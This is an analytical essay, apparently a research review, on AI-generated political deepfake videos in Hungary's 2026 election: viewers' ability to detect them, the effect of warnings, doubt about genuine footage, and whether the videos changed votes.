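The differences in confidence between groups of Hungarians are hard to interpret. On a five-point scale, respondents aged 18 to 29 rated their ability to spot fakes at 4.3 on average, while those aged 65 and over rated theirs below 3. People with only a primary education averaged 3.25, and those who had finished secondary school or university were close to 4. Tisza supporters averaged above 4 and Fidesz supporters 3.2. The more confident groups also reported noticing more AI-generated videos. They may have been better at spotting them, but people who think they are good at it may also call more videos fake, including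 real ones.

American results suggest that young people may be overconfident. In the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, most people aged 18 to 34 said they could recognise AI-generated content, yet 80% of them identified AI images only half the time, according to The Nation (2026). That test used a handful of still portraits, so it is weak evidence about video. Xue's older participants scored lower than younger ones but did not lower their expectations to match. Older Hungarians did rate themselves lower, but nobody has tested whether their ratings were low enough to match their ability.

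Overconfidence may also help fakes spread. Participants in Xue's study who were overconfident in their answers were somewhat more inclined to judge clips real, and were also more willing to send friends or family the clips they thought were real. These are correlations from a test in which people made both judgements one after the other, so they do not prove that overconfidence causes sharing.

### When viewers know that a video is fake

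The government's AI commissioner claimed that everyone could see the Fidesz videos were AI-generated. Even if that was true, the videos could still have had an effect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested what happens when viewers learn beforehand that a video is a deepfake.

In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, in which a fictional local official called John Carter admitted taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone then said whether they thought Carter was guilty and explained why. The third experiment took place in Britain and used an AI-generated confession by a fictional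 vegan influencer who had eaten meat.

The percentages below are for people who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Total participants | Deepfake with specific warning | Deepfake without warning | Control video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | 175 | 53% | Not tested | 12% |
| 2: bribe | 275 | 47% | 86% | 10% |
| 3: eating meat | 223 | 56% | 88% | Not tested |

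In the second experiment, the warning removed about half of the difference between the deepfake and the control video. Some of the remaining effect could have come from people who did not believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky also separately analysed those who agreed that the video was fake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people (54%) still relied on it to find Carter guilty. So did 45% in the second experiment, which included some people who had read only a general warning about deepfakes, and 50% in the third.

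There are two reasons not to apply these percentages directly to Hungary. Some groups were small. The 47% comes from 34 people, so its margin of error is about 17 points either way. The larger problem is that Carter is fictional. Participants had to decide whether he was guilty after seeing a fake video of him inside a made-up story. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, as they would in a film, rather than as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in people's explanations but could not rule it out.

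Spearing and colleagues tested the same idea with much larger samples, in two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a fictional politician of being the driver. Those who had read a warning still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than a control group that saw no video. In the second experiment, some heard that the supposed witness had fraud convictions. That information and the warning together cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with a respectable witness and no warning.

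The larger samples make chance an unlikely explanation, but the story was still fictional and offered no other suspect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a gap in their understanding of an event and may fill it with an accusation they know is unreliable. Hungarian voters already had years of news about Magyar to draw on, so the von der Leyen telephone video had no such gap to fill. But the experimental warnings were much harder to miss than a TikTok label. Spearing's stayed on the screen for at least five seconds before the video began, whereas viewers may not read a label in small print.

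PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which deepfakes made people feel worse about politicians even when they did not believe the videos. Fact-checks made people less likely to think the footage was real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feelings had largely faded by the end of the week. In Hungary, however, new videos kept appearing, so viewers' bad feelings may not have had time to fade.

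These results suggest that labelling the Hungarian videos helps but does not make a false accusation harmless. If viewers noticed Hunywood's labels, the labels probably reduced the influence of its celebrity clips but did not eliminate it. Laws that require labels, such as the EU's AI Act, will therefore probably make deepfakes less influential but not stop them from influencing people.

### Doubting real footage

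People who know that convincing fakes exist can also reject genuine videos. Xue's participants called 36.5% of the real clips AI-generated, nearly as often as they mistook AI-generated clips for real ones. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, the figure was 36% for all real clips and about 52% for real scenes of nature. Half the clips in that study were real, and viewers answered "real" slightly more than half the time. These averages do not support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that viewers tended to assume videos were synthetic.

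Seeing AI-generated videos may make the problem worse. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a study of 100 people, one group watched realistic AI-generated videos and a control group watched real ones. Both groups then watched genuine videos, and seeing the AI-generated videos first disrupted people's confidence in the genuine ones. A feed that mixes real and fake clips could have the same effect.

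False warnings can also discredit true evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that the genuine recording of Carter's confession was a deepfake. The share who found him guilty based on the video fell from 90% to 66%. In the third experiment, the same false warning reduced it only from 83% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also made people less sure of Carter's guilt when the video was real, although it did not make them more likely to say the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend against general warnings.

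Politicians can take advantage of this doubt by claiming that an embarrassing but genuine recording is AI-generated, which gives their supporters a reason to ignore it. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated political video, cites a news report of a possible American example. Donald Trump said that a video of someone throwing items from the White House was AI-generated after his team had indicated that it was real.

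Demény and colleagues explain the liar's dividend but give no Hungarian case, and none seems to have come to light from the campaign. Medián's survey does not show how often ordinary voters doubted real footage either. The 52% who had been unsure could have been looking at a realistic fake or at a real video that seemed fake, and there is no reported figure for people who dismissed a video and later learned that it was genuine. Someone who noticed that the newsreader in BrüsszelÜzem's reports was artificial could easily have decided that the real clips of Magyar were fake too.

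## Whether the videos changed votes

After Tisza's landslide, Hungarian researchers and foreign campaigners mostly treated the AI-generated videos as a failure. *Breaking the Spell*, D-Hub's review of the election, calls them an "AI flop". The argument rests on the result, polls about the war and expert opinion, none of which measures how the videos affected votes.

### Fear of war in the polls

The execution film and many other AI-generated videos were about war, so fear of war is a reasonable place to look for an effect. Policy Solutions, a Budapest think tank, found that the share of Hungarians who perceived an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in its March 2026 report. Political Capital cites both numbers in a July 2026 study of why Fidesz's disinformation failed. *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (Demeny and Krekó, 2026) gives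 the same numbers but leaves out the word "immediate". The difference matters because people can think a war is possible without expecting it soon, and neither publication includes the survey question.

The other much-quoted figure comes from the Medián survey of 23 to 26 March, in which 37% said they had believed a fake. Medián also asked its 1,000 adult respondents whether Ukraine, with EU and NATO support, was trying to pull Hungary into the war. According to Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal*, 62% thought this was definitely or probably false. European Pravda's *Poll shows whether Hungarians believe Orbán's claims about alleged threat from Ukraine* (2026) adds that 29% thought it might be true. The match with Policy Solutions' 29% is a coincidence, since that figure is for a different question.

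Most of the people who accepted the claim already supported Fidesz. Among the party's voters, 78% believed it at least to some extent and 67% were certain of it. If about 280 of the 1,000 respondents supported Fidesz, about 218 of them accepted the claim, which is three-quarters of the roughly 290 respondents who accepted it. Undecided voters rejected it by 53% to 23%.

Fear of war had helped Fidesz much more in 2022. In an interview published by Teczár (2026), *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, Péter Krekó, the director of Political Capital, recalled that more than half of voters that year made their choice believing that an opposition government would send men to the front. Fidesz had no comparable video generators then, but the message evidently worked without them when Russia had just invaded Ukraine. The generators did not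 make it as effective again in 2026.

Support for Fidesz fell slightly while the videos were multiplying. *Voting preferences shifted in Tisza's favour in March* (Racz, 2026) averaged the results of five pollsters. Fidesz fell from 31.3% of all eligible voters in February to 29.8% in March, while Tisza rose from 39% to 40%. All five pollsters found that Tisza's lead had grown. The undecided share also rose, from 18.7% to 21.6%, so some former Fidesz supporters may have become undecided rather than switched to Tisza.

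### Why the alarms may have worn out

In its July study, Political Capital argues that the AI campaign reached many people but mainly reinforced what Fidesz's supporters already thought. In the Hungarian edition, Political Capital (2026) writes that the fearmongering hardly worked outside that group. Each threat had to seem nearer and more frightening than the last to keep its effect, until voters had heard too many warnings.

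Voters' reaction to an incident in the last week of the campaign fits this explanation. An explosive device was found near the Serbian section of TurkStream, a pipeline that carries Russian gas, and Medián polled voters about it on 7 and 8 April. Among Fidesz voters, 59% saw a serious threat and 18% a politically motivated provocation, while most undecided voters thought the incident was staged. No AI-generated video was involved, so this scepticism suggests that people were tired of alarms in general.

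Ágnes Urbán, director of the research group Mérték Media Monitor, told Teczár that fear cannot be intensified beyond a certain level. By the 2024 European election, she said, the war was two years old and clearly nobody wanted to join it. She also thought Fidesz had begun using AI "too early and in too cheap a way". Her example was an image of the German politician Manfred Weber leading Magyar on a leash, which even an unsophisticated voter might suspect was manipulated.

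Urbán noted that most commenters objected strongly to such content, even on the Facebook pages of pro-government media. Commenters are a self-selected group, but 90% of respondents in Medián's survey also called AI-generated or manipulated videos in politics entirely unacceptable. Political Capital takes that figure as a sign that the videos were unlikely to work. It is a weak sign because people can object to a video and still be influenced by it, just as participants in the deepfake experiments relied on a confession they knew to be fake.

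The end of political advertising on Google and Meta complicates the argument that the alarms had worn out. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its allies spent €9.2 million on political adverts on the two companies' platforms, 87% of all such spending in Hungary. Urbán called the importance of the ban "hard to overestimate". Political Capital agrees that it ended Fidesz's dominance online, but says the campaign did not fail for lack of reach. Both could be true if the remaining views came mostly from people who already supported the party. But if the ban kept undecided voters from seeing the videos, the videos' failure is weak evidence of how persuasive those voters would have found them.

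### A challenger who talked about hospitals

*Breaking the Spell* describes how Magyar illustrated Tisza's message about public services by touring hospitals with a thermometer during heat waves to show how hot the wards were. Patients and their families could check what he said against their own experience, which was impossible with claims about a war that had not happened.

Urbán gave the economy considerable weight. She had begun to change her mind about propaganda before the election, after hearing the argument on a podcast that economic data could predict the result and that propaganda made little difference. OSW (2026), the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, also considered the worsening economy a significant influence on voters. Krekó was warier of economic explanations. He and Demeny point out that stagnation, corruption and poor services were not new, and that in earlier elections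 Fidesz had managed to blame its problems on Brussels, migrants or the financier George Soros.

In their view, the difference in 2026 was a credible challenger. In June 2025 Medián found that 53% of Hungarians thought Magyar would make a competent prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán, and more people expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. Most of the campaign's best-known AI-generated videos came later, when many voters already saw Magyar as competent, and reversing that opinion is harder than preventing it.

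These accounts agree on much, but they are not independent of one another. Krekó directs the institute behind the July study, co-wrote the September article and was one of the two people Teczár interviewed.

### Magyar's warnings and his use of the attacks

Magyar often warned his supporters of an attack before it came, sometimes drawing on leaks and on what he knew from his years inside Fidesz. Psychologists call this prebunking. A warning, ideally with a weakened example of the coming message, helps people prepare objections and recognise the message when it arrives. On 10 March, for example, Magyar accused Fidesz of preparing a smear campaign, which gave supporters who heard him a reason to distrust an unfamiliar account that attacked him a week later.

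A warning may also discourage an attack. Political Capital suggests that parts of the pro-government media may have held back on an alleged sex video of two prominent Tisza figures because Magyar's side had already warned the public about it.

The effect of the warnings is unknown, because nobody seems to have compared voters who heard them with voters who did not. Magyar's followers were the most likely to hear them and probably needed protection least. A politician who tells supporters to expect a smear also gives them a reason to dismiss damaging stories that are true.

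According to *Breaking the Spell*, Magyar also turned AI-generated attacks into jokes and memes, though he used little AI-generated content himself. His followers saw the fakes alongside his mockery, so they were unlikely to take them as real. But he also showed the accusations to people who might otherwise have missed them.

Magyar had a large Facebook audience for the recycled AI attacks. Between 13 January and 13 March, his 50 most popular posts there drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. From 2 to 9 April, he received about 50% more interactions than Orbán with fewer posts (61 against 81). But these totals cover all kinds of posts, so they don't show how well the recycled AI attacks did. Committed supporters can also produce a great many interactions on their own, so high totals don't show that undecided voters were engaging.

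### Repsense's study of rebuttals

Repsense, a company that analyses how stories spread online, concluded that the public had answered state-backed propaganda faster than it could spread. According to Baltic News' *Study*, Repsense collected about 180,000 Facebook posts and comments from 19 December 2025 to 23 March 2026. Software grouped them by meaning across 20 periods into 162 threads, each following one story. Repsense then scored every thread on 12 measures, including sentiment, signs of coordination and "viral intensity", an index of how fast and how far a story spreads. Separately, it sorted more than 15,000 TikTok videos from December to April into 101 themes.

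Its clearest case, which did not involve AI, was a flag display at a Tisza march in Budapest on 15 March. Eight or nine young men unfurled a four-metre Ukrainian flag while photographers waited on balconies above. Within a day the news site 444.hu had identified them as members of a digital campaign agency linked to Fidesz. The original story scored 28 for viral intensity. The story of their exposure scored 44, 57% more, and reached half of its total audience in less than an hour.

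Repsense reports the same pattern in every case it documented. Among the cases Baltic News names, only the Fidesz execution film is an AI-generated video, and Baltic News gives no scores for it. The film is also a poor example of debunking, because Fidesz had already called the execution a nightmare that had not happened. In the flag case, 444.hu could reveal who had carried the flag. Replies to the film were more likely to express disgust than to correct a mistake, and an angry post that includes the film brings it new viewers.

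Baltic News describes viral-intensity scores for the study's Facebook threads but not for its TikTok themes, so the TikTok half is less informative than its size suggests. Baltic News also reports that the number of TikTok posts rose 16-fold between December and March and that Kremlin narratives spread mainly through Fidesz's own channels and pro-government media, rather than through a separate covert network.

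Repsense acknowledges that Facebook discussions over-represent committed partisans and that its results are not an opinion poll. Its co-founder, Mykolas Katkus, still concludes that Hungarians developed a collective ability to detect and reject manipulation. The data cannot support that conclusion, because a widely shared rebuttal may never have reached the people who believed the original. Repsense also sells this kind of analysis to governments, defence institutions and businesses, so it benefits when its measurements seem to explain an election.

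### What the defeat leaves open

Tisza finished about 1.2 million votes ahead of Fidesz, based on the vote shares in *Breaking the Spell* (55.3% to 36.7%). Without the videos, Tisza would have won by about 1.3 million if they had gained Fidesz 100,000 votes, or by about 1.1 million if they had cost it 100,000. The official count would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the videos helped or hurt Fidesz.

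The fall in the fear of war also doesn't show whether the videos had an effect. Fear dropped by 17 percentage points during a year of AI-generated war videos, but it might have dropped by 25 without them. Events in the war, or people getting used to it, could have reduced the fear while the videos slowed the decline.

Fidesz's 2.4 million votes were about 30% of registered voters, or slightly less without votes from abroad. This was close to the party's 29.8% in Racz's average of the March polls, so there is no sign that videos from the final weeks brought it a mass of new voters. They could still have brought smaller gains if Fidesz was losing about as many voters for other reasons.

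Fidesz's allies also spread the same claims by many other means, so a voter who believed in the invented Tisza tax plan could have got the idea from a newspaper or a poster rather than a video. In Mérték's *Túlfeszített húr* ("Overstretched String"), Urbán and two colleagues describe free special editions of the tabloid Bors, which ran to more than four million copies and covered the tax plan and the horrors of war. The government spent over 8 billion forints advertising a public consultation about the plan in 374 media outlets.

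Even people who avoided social media may have seen AI-generated videos, because the public broadcaster's news programme showed one from NEM, the pro-Fidesz campaign group. In it, an invented passer-by rejected the supposed tax plan. Such broadcasts make it hard to find a group of voters that the campaign did not reach.

Fidesz's continued use of the videos is not evidence that they worked. Political Capital argues that the party had come to believe its own claims of certain victory, partly because friendly pollsters kept showing it ahead. A campaign team that trusted those polls would have had little reason to change its approach.

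### Did the videos hold loyal voters?

The videos could most plausibly have helped Fidesz by keeping its supporters from drifting away or staying at home. In an earlier campaign briefing, OSW (2026) concluded that the party was using the issue of war effectively to consolidate its base, since more than half of Fidesz voters expected a Tisza victory to bring war. But it is unclear whether people support Fidesz because they fear war or believe its warnings because they already support it.

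Republikon's March poll offers some support for the same view. Tisza led by nine points both among everyone who named a party and among those certain to vote. If Fidesz supporters had been discouraged, the gap should have been wider among certain voters. Republikon concluded that Fidesz had reached its own supporters. But rallies, local organisers and fear of losing power can also bring loyal voters to the polls.

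The campaign may also have influenced voters outside the base. When Medián asked who was more to blame for the tension between Hungary and Ukraine, 46% of all respondents named the Hungarian government and 33% the Ukrainian one. Among undecided voters, 37% blamed Ukraine and 28% their own government, which Political Capital took as a sign that the campaign had some effect on them. But if about 200 respondents were undecided, a nine-point gap could be due to chance. There is also no earlier figure to show whether their opinion had changed.

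Research from other countries doesn't rule out that the videos persuaded voters. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports on a Utah Valley University study that reached that conclusion. The effect on an election may still be small, because genuine campaign videos may change few minds. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of Chinese influence on TikTok, cites a field experiment in which influencers on the app had substantial effects on Americans' political attitudes. However, influencers have regular followers, unlike a three-week-old anonymous account.

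The videos could also have cost Fidesz votes. Urbán thinks researchers gave too little attention to people who saw the propaganda and did not believe it, especially young people, who may have become politically active because of it. Record turnout fits this explanation, but a close-looking contest and a popular challenger could explain it equally well. According to Telex, the Publicus Institute found in November 2025 that 78% of opposition supporters, but only 26% of undecided voters, thought Fidesz was using AI videos deceptively. At that stage, any anger at the videos was mostly among people who already opposed Orbán.

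### Harm that a vote count cannot show

Two days before the election, Political Capital described the impact of AI-generated content on the campaign as "massive", based on how many people in a survey had seen such videos and felt unsure what was real. In July it concluded from the same survey that the videos had won few new supporters. Between those two assessments, Krekó and colleagues called the campaign "only partially successful" in swaying opinion.

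A voter can come away confused without changing sides. Urbán and her co-authors at Mérték argue that lifelike fakes undermine the credibility of information, on which democratic debate depends. After a year of invented threats, many voters were ready to dismiss the report of the pipeline device. They may have been right to be suspicious, but the same distrust would be dangerous in a real emergency. Years of other propaganda could also have produced that distrust without AI.

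Hostility to Ukraine may also last. DW cites a poll for the European Council on Foreign Relations in which 62% of Fidesz supporters saw Ukraine as an adversary. OSW reports that about as many Hungarians saw Ukraine as a threat (50%) as Russia (47%), and attributes this mainly to Fidesz's messages. Those messages began long before the AI-generated videos, which at most reinforced them.

Opinions of Magyar seem to have been less fixed. A Medián poll in the week after the election found that a fifth of Fidesz voters thought him suitable to be prime minister. Winning may have improved his image, and there is no comparable figure for people who had seen the videos attacking him.

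### What would settle the question

No published study appears to compare Hungarians who saw the videos with similar people who did not. The Medián survey recorded who had noticed AI-generated political videos, but comparing the party support of those who had and those who had not would be misleading. Assuming the sample included 464 Tisza and 280 Fidesz supporters, about 408 Tisza and 148 Fidesz supporters had noticed such videos, while about 56 and 132 had not. It is more likely that Tisza's supporters recognised more fakes or came across more of them than that the videos won Tisza many votes.

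Random assignment avoids this problem because it makes the two groups alike before they watch the videos. *Foreign influencer operations* randomly assigned some people to watch TikTok videos by pro-China influencers or state media and others to watch unrelated popular videos. In one part of the experiment, participants could scroll past videos, as they would at home. A Hungarian version could use BrüsszelÜzem's fake news reports and measure opinions of Magyar before the videos, immediately afterwards and some weeks later.

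Effects seen right after one video may not last through a whole campaign. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a longer field experiment with 4,423 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The experiment tested conversations rather than videos, and only about one in 1,100 people invited took part, so its result does not transfer directly to Hungary. Its design is still useful because it followed people for weeks in their ordinary lives and 81% of each group answered the final survey.

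Effects on votes are harder to study than effects on opinions because even a small effect matters, and detecting one requires a huge sample. One percent of Hungary's electorate is 81,000 people. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, a study needs roughly 16 × p(1 − p)/d² people in each group, where p is the share voting for Fidesz and d is the difference in that share. If p is 30%, detecting a one-point difference takes about 33,600 people per group, and detecting a two-point difference takes about 8,400.

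With enough people, the competing explanations would produce different results:

| Explanation | People who saw the videos, compared with similar people who did not |
|---|---|
| The videos had no effect | Same opinions, turnout and vote |
| They held loyal voters | Fidesz supporters vote more often and defect less |
| They provoked a backlash | Undecided voters and opponents turn out more for Tisza |
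| They damaged trust | Less belief in genuine footage months later, whatever the vote |

More than one row of the table could be true, since a video might keep a pensioner loyal to Fidesz and also prompt her grandson to turn out for Tisza. An experiment now could not recreate the spring of 2026, when voters did not know who would win. TikTok's viewing records, matched with surveys of consenting users from that time, would be better evidence, if the company still has the records and would let researchers use them.
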